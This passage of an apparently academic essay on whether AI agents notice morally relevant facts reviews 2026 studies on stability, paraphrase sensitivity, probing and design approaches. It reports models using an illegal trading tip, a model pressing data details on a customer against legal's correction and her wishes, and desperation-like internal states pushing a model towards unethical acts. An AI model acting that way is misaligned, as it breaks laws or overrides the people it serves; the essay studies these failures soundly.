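Stability is necessary for moral sensitivity because a model that drops the boy from its list after reading about a picnic is not reliably responding to him. Kilov and colleagues stress that stability is not sufficient. A model could give the same vague answer every time, mentioning wellbeing, fairness and trust whatever the case. Comparison with the floor would reveal an extreme version of this, since the answers would be just as similar for unrelated cases, but it would not reveal a consistent blind spot. The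 girl who never noticed that the maid was tired could pass by listing the same features of her household every day, since these lists would differ from those she gave for other people's households.

An average score can also hide the one omission that matters. Suppose a model lists ten features of the clean rota case, including the boy. In its list for the noisy version, nine of them still have a match that scores 0.86, but the boy is missing, and the closest match for him scores only 0.60. The average is (9 × 0.86 + 0.60) / 10, or about 0.83, which is well within the eight models' range.

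### Why the findings need not conflict

The results of the 2025 experiments, the emotional stories and the stability test seem to conflict on whether noise distracts language models, but several differences between the studies could explain this. The stability test used much newer models and had them reason at length before answering, and such reasoning had reduced the effect of the emotional stories in the earlier study. Some of the improvement is therefore probably real.

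The tasks also differed, as Shaw and colleagues mostly studied judgements and choices, while the stability test used lists of features. A model could list the same features after reading about a foul smell but weigh them differently, much as Paul saw the woman's discomfort as clearly as Joan did but stayed in his seat.

Finally, the cases in the stability test may have been easier. The researchers chose them partly with a dictionary that scores words for their moral associations, and preferred cases where the intended moral concern was clearest. In 2025 they had deliberately removed such words. The newer test shows that noise seldom distracts models from clearly marked features, but the worker's remark about her son might contain no word that such a dictionary would score.

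Moral sensitivity also requires an answer to change when a relevant fact changes. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested 22 models on dilemmas such as whether to kill a gang leader when only his death would save some hostages. The researchers then stated the benefits of breaking the rule more explicitly, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with the agent's own family. Nearly all the models became more likely to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points.

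Stating the benefits mostly changes what stands out, since any reader of the original case could already work out that hostages might die if nobody acted. Replacing strangers with family changes the facts. On average, the models responded most strongly to stated benefits, so their choices seem to depend partly on what stands out. In a small survey of 132 people, stating the benefits shifted responses by 8 points, while making the victims relatives shifted them by 12. Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily respond to the changes as people did.

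### An agent with something else to do

In all these studies, researchers ask the model for a judgement, a choice or a list. The question directs its attention to morality, as if somebody had tapped John on the shoulder and asked whether any passenger needed help. To find out whether an agent notices without being prompted, researchers would have to give it an ordinary task, include a morally relevant fact in the material and ask nothing about ethics. They would also have to run the task without that fact, to see whether it changed the agent's response.

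*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) comes somewhat closer to this by giving nine models jobs to do. In one scenario, the model works in technical support for a company that wants it to identify customers who need a better plan. A confused elderly customer has already turned down an upgrade because she can't afford it, and the model must decide whether to recommend it again. The researchers varied the price from a trivial fee to half her monthly pension, and wrote five versions of the text that differed only in wording.

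Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade 96 per cent of the time at the lowest price and 2 per cent at the highest. It evidently responded to the burden on the customer, though nobody had asked it for an ethical opinion. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large hardly changed their recommendations. But the script gave the model the customer's confusion and her budget, and ended at the decision to which they were relevant. The rota agent would have to find the relevant email among hundreds and connect it with a row in a spreadsheet.

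Rewording a scenario changed the models' choices much more than it should have. In one scenario, at one level of seriousness, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose a given action 99 percentage points more often under one paraphrase than under another. Eight of the nine models had a difference of more than 50 points in at least one such comparison. GPT-5.4, whose lists of features had been stable in the test by Kilov and colleagues, showed a difference of 97 points. The two studies used different cases and kinds of variation, but together they suggest that a model can consistently describe what matters and still act inconsistently.

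Libert and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind may not yet have policies coherent enough to align with anyone's values. Three scenarios are too few to support that conclusion. They also chose dilemmas in which both options were defensible, and did not test whether the same paraphrases would sway people. Still, a firm that tested its rota agent with one set of instructions would have little assurance of how it would behave with another.

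Even in a realistic test, an agent's behaviour alone may not reveal why it went wrong. Libert and colleagues also tested models in an older scenario, in which a trading agent receives a tip it cannot legally use. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 never used it. Mistral Small used it in 59 to 76 per cent of runs, depending on how random its output was set to be, and DeepSeek V3.1 in 5 to 53 per cent. A model that used the tip might have failed to treat the law as relevant, as John failed to consider the woman's discomfort, or it might have taken the law into account and preferred the profit. Asking the model afterwards would help only if its answer reflected how it had made the decision, and a question about the law could prompt it to bring up the law for the first time.

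### Whether the information is there and whether the model uses it

Researchers can also look inside a model. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) uses linear probing on three small open models. A model processes a sentence as long lists of numbers. The researcher records these numbers for moral sentences and for matched neutral ones, then looks for a weighted sum that is high for the moral sentences and low for the neutral ones. If the same weights also separate new moral and neutral sentences, the numbers contain information about moral content.

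Reblitz-Richardson trained a separate probe for each of six kinds of moral concern, including harm, unfairness and betrayal. At its best layer, each probe classified every new sentence correctly, but each test used very few sentences. The six probe directions were distinct but overlapped, with an average cosine of about 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six similar probes for non-moral concepts such as tense and topic. The study does not rule out that the moral directions share emotional charge rather than morality. When a program grouped the moral sentences by their activations alone, without labels, the groups barely matched the six kinds of concern.

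Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that being able to decode information from a model does not show that the model uses it. The same is true of people. An engineer with a recording of the signals from John's eyes could probably work out that a woman nearby was carrying two heavy bags. The information had reached John's nervous system, but it made no difference to what he did.

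Interventions provide better evidence. Sauter and Schirmer found a direction in some models' internal activity that corresponded to how much context affected the models' judgements. By adding or subtracting activity along this direction, they could make a model more or less responsive to context. This shows that such activity can influence a judgement, but not whether it usually does so when an agent is busy with another task.

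The distinction between having an ability and producing the right output is also central to *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, which Julia Haas and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026. Freire and colleagues summarise three difficulties from it. First, a good answer may reproduce something from the training data rather than result from reasoning about the case (the "facsimile problem"). Second, moral decisions depend on many considerations at once, so a tester has to vary both relevant and irrelevant ones. Third, a model can answer from several incompatible moral points of view, so a tester may mistake one of them for a settled outlook.

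The facsimile problem is especially serious for noticing what matters morally. Stories about working mothers and school gates are common, so a model may have learned to mention childcare whenever it reads one. It might be less likely to notice that a worker needs the early shift because the only bus that takes his wheelchair runs at that time. Testers therefore need new situations as well as new wordings of old ones.

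### How designers could make an agent notice

The most direct approach is to give the agent explicit rules. The firm could require it to check, before moving anyone's shift, whether that person has mentioned a commitment at the new time. This addresses the second step of the argument from noticing, that an agent cannot always settle what to consider through its own earlier deliberation. The firm's managers have deliberated for it, much as whoever introduced the swab count did for surgeons. A rule can also be inspected, and corrected when it proves inadequate.

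But the rule has to name the right feature, and if ethics cannot be codified, no list of such rules will be complete. The man who depends on the bus may have said only that he has trouble getting to work, without mentioning a commitment. A rule that merely forbids something, such as "do not treat staff unfairly", does even less to help the agent notice a fact. An agent can also follow a policy so firmly that it ignores new facts. In another of Libert and colleagues' scenarios, a customer asks a financial company how it uses her data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 insisted on giving her the details even after the legal department had reported errors in them and she had said she would rather read the policy online.

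Alternatively, developers can train an agent in the hope that it will pick out what matters without a rule for each case. Anthropic largely takes this approach with its Claude models. Its constitution, published in January 2026, describes the values and character it wants the models to have. The document mostly explains the reasons behind its guidance and relies on the models' judgement, but it absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping anyone make weapons that could cause mass casualties.

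This kind of training addresses the third step, that feelings and concerns shape attention, by trying to produce something that shapes attention in the same way. It resembles Aristotle's habituation in relying on many examples and corrections, and it has the same weakness, that learners tend to miss what their trainers miss. It also depends on feedback, so if the people who rate a model's work see only that the rota is cheaper, they will reward the model for overlooking the boy. Shaw and colleagues found that further training to follow instructions may have made some models more susceptible to irrelevant stories. Libert and colleagues acknowledge a different risk in training for consistency, which is that the easiest way to score well on their measures may be to hold one rigid preference and make explicit exceptions to it.

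Designers can also build in a procedure that makes the agent look or ask for missing facts. This addresses the first step, that deliberation works only on what is before the agent, by putting more before it. The rota agent could send everyone a draft and ask whether it causes problems, as the conscientious manager did. It could then learn about the wheelchair and the bus as well as the boy, without needing to recognise the importance of a remark in an old email.

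There is some evidence that models can identify what further information might matter. When Kilov and colleagues asked them to do this, four of the six models did better than people on the published cases. Gemini 1.5 Flash also did better on the new cases, although it had been worse than people at picking out the features already there. But these models were asked what was missing, and an agent that has to decide for itself when to ask faces the original problem again, since it needs some reason to suspect a gap. The procedure is therefore more dependable if the agent runs it every time.

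Some procedures leave facts out. Shaw and colleagues suggest separating fact-gathering from the decision and cutting the material down to the core facts of the case. This would keep irrelevant stories about foul smells from influencing the decision. But a person or program has to choose the core facts, and if that choice omits the remark about the school, even a perfect reasoner cannot consider it.

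The approaches work best together. A fixed procedure can make the agent ask the staff, training can help it understand a hesitant reply, and a rule can stop it from publishing the rota before anyone has answered. How much each contributes is unknown, because none of these researchers compared them in an agent that was busy with another task.

### Whether a system without feeling can be receptive

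If an agent reliably found the email about the boy and changed the rota, whether it was receptive would depend on the sense of the word. It would be open to the situation as Joan is, at least in picking out the relevant fact. The evidence about people suggested that instructions and principles can direct attention where sympathy does not, so it gives no reason to think that a machine must feel something to find the email.

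Receptivity to duty is harder to attribute to a machine. Freire and colleagues distinguish the ability to identify and weigh moral considerations from the capacity to act for moral reasons and be responsible for one's actions. They report that most accounts of human moral judgement also include feeling, bodily experience and participation in social life. They say that current language models lack moral competence if it requires motivation and concern for others.

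Someone who thinks feeling is essential to recognising what matters morally can appeal to either Kant or Aristotle. A language model might resemble Kant's "morally dead" human being, able to classify an action as wrong without feeling bound not to do it. For Aristotle, pleasure and pain make things appear good or bad, so nothing would appear good or bad to a system that felt neither. It could at most reproduce what people say about how things appear to them.

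A defender of machines can reply that Kant was describing human beings. He says in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (5:76) that respect for the law presupposes sensibility, so a being without sensibility cannot be said to have respect. Such a being would have no inclinations to overcome and so would not need the feeling. If reason alone could move a machine, its lack of feeling would not be a defect.

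A holy will, in Kant's sense, always agrees with the moral law. A model that reverses its decision when someone rewords the instructions shows no sign of having such a will. Lacking inclinations would not be enough to give it one, since a calculator has no inclinations and no will.

The reply to Aristotle is more promising. In the experiments on what comes to mind, stored values influenced which dinners people thought of, whether or not they felt anything at the time. Training could leave something similar in a machine, so that facts about people's needs tend to affect what it does next. A functionalist, who identifies mental states by what they do rather than what they are made of, might say that this is a kind of concern. An opponent will say that nothing matters to the machine and that it has only the effects of concern.

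Shaw and colleagues describe work by Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), who looked for states in a language model that work as emotions do. They found patterns of internal activity that tend to occur in situations people associate with particular emotions. Patterns related to desperation seemed to push the model towards unethical actions. So if machines have something that plays the role of feeling, it may mislead as well as help them, and designers will need to train it as Aristotle thought parents should train children's feelings.

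None of this shows that the model felt desperate. Freire and colleagues report a survey in which AI researchers gave a median estimate of a 1 per cent chance that any AI system had subjective experience in 2024, rising to 25 per cent by 2034 and 70 per cent by 2100. These figures are opinions rather than measurements. Some experts think the right organisation of information would be enough for experience, while others think it requires a living body.

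It matters more to the people on the rota whether the agent will give weight to what it detects when this conflicts with its instructions. An agent could become very good at detecting loneliness, confusion or fear and use this to sell people things, as the telephone fraudster did. The test with the elderly customer is useful here because the company's interest and hers diverge as the price rises. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost stopped recommending the upgrade once it would cost half her pension. Its designers can observe that behaviour, and try to make it persist when the wording changes, without first settling whether the model felt anything for her.
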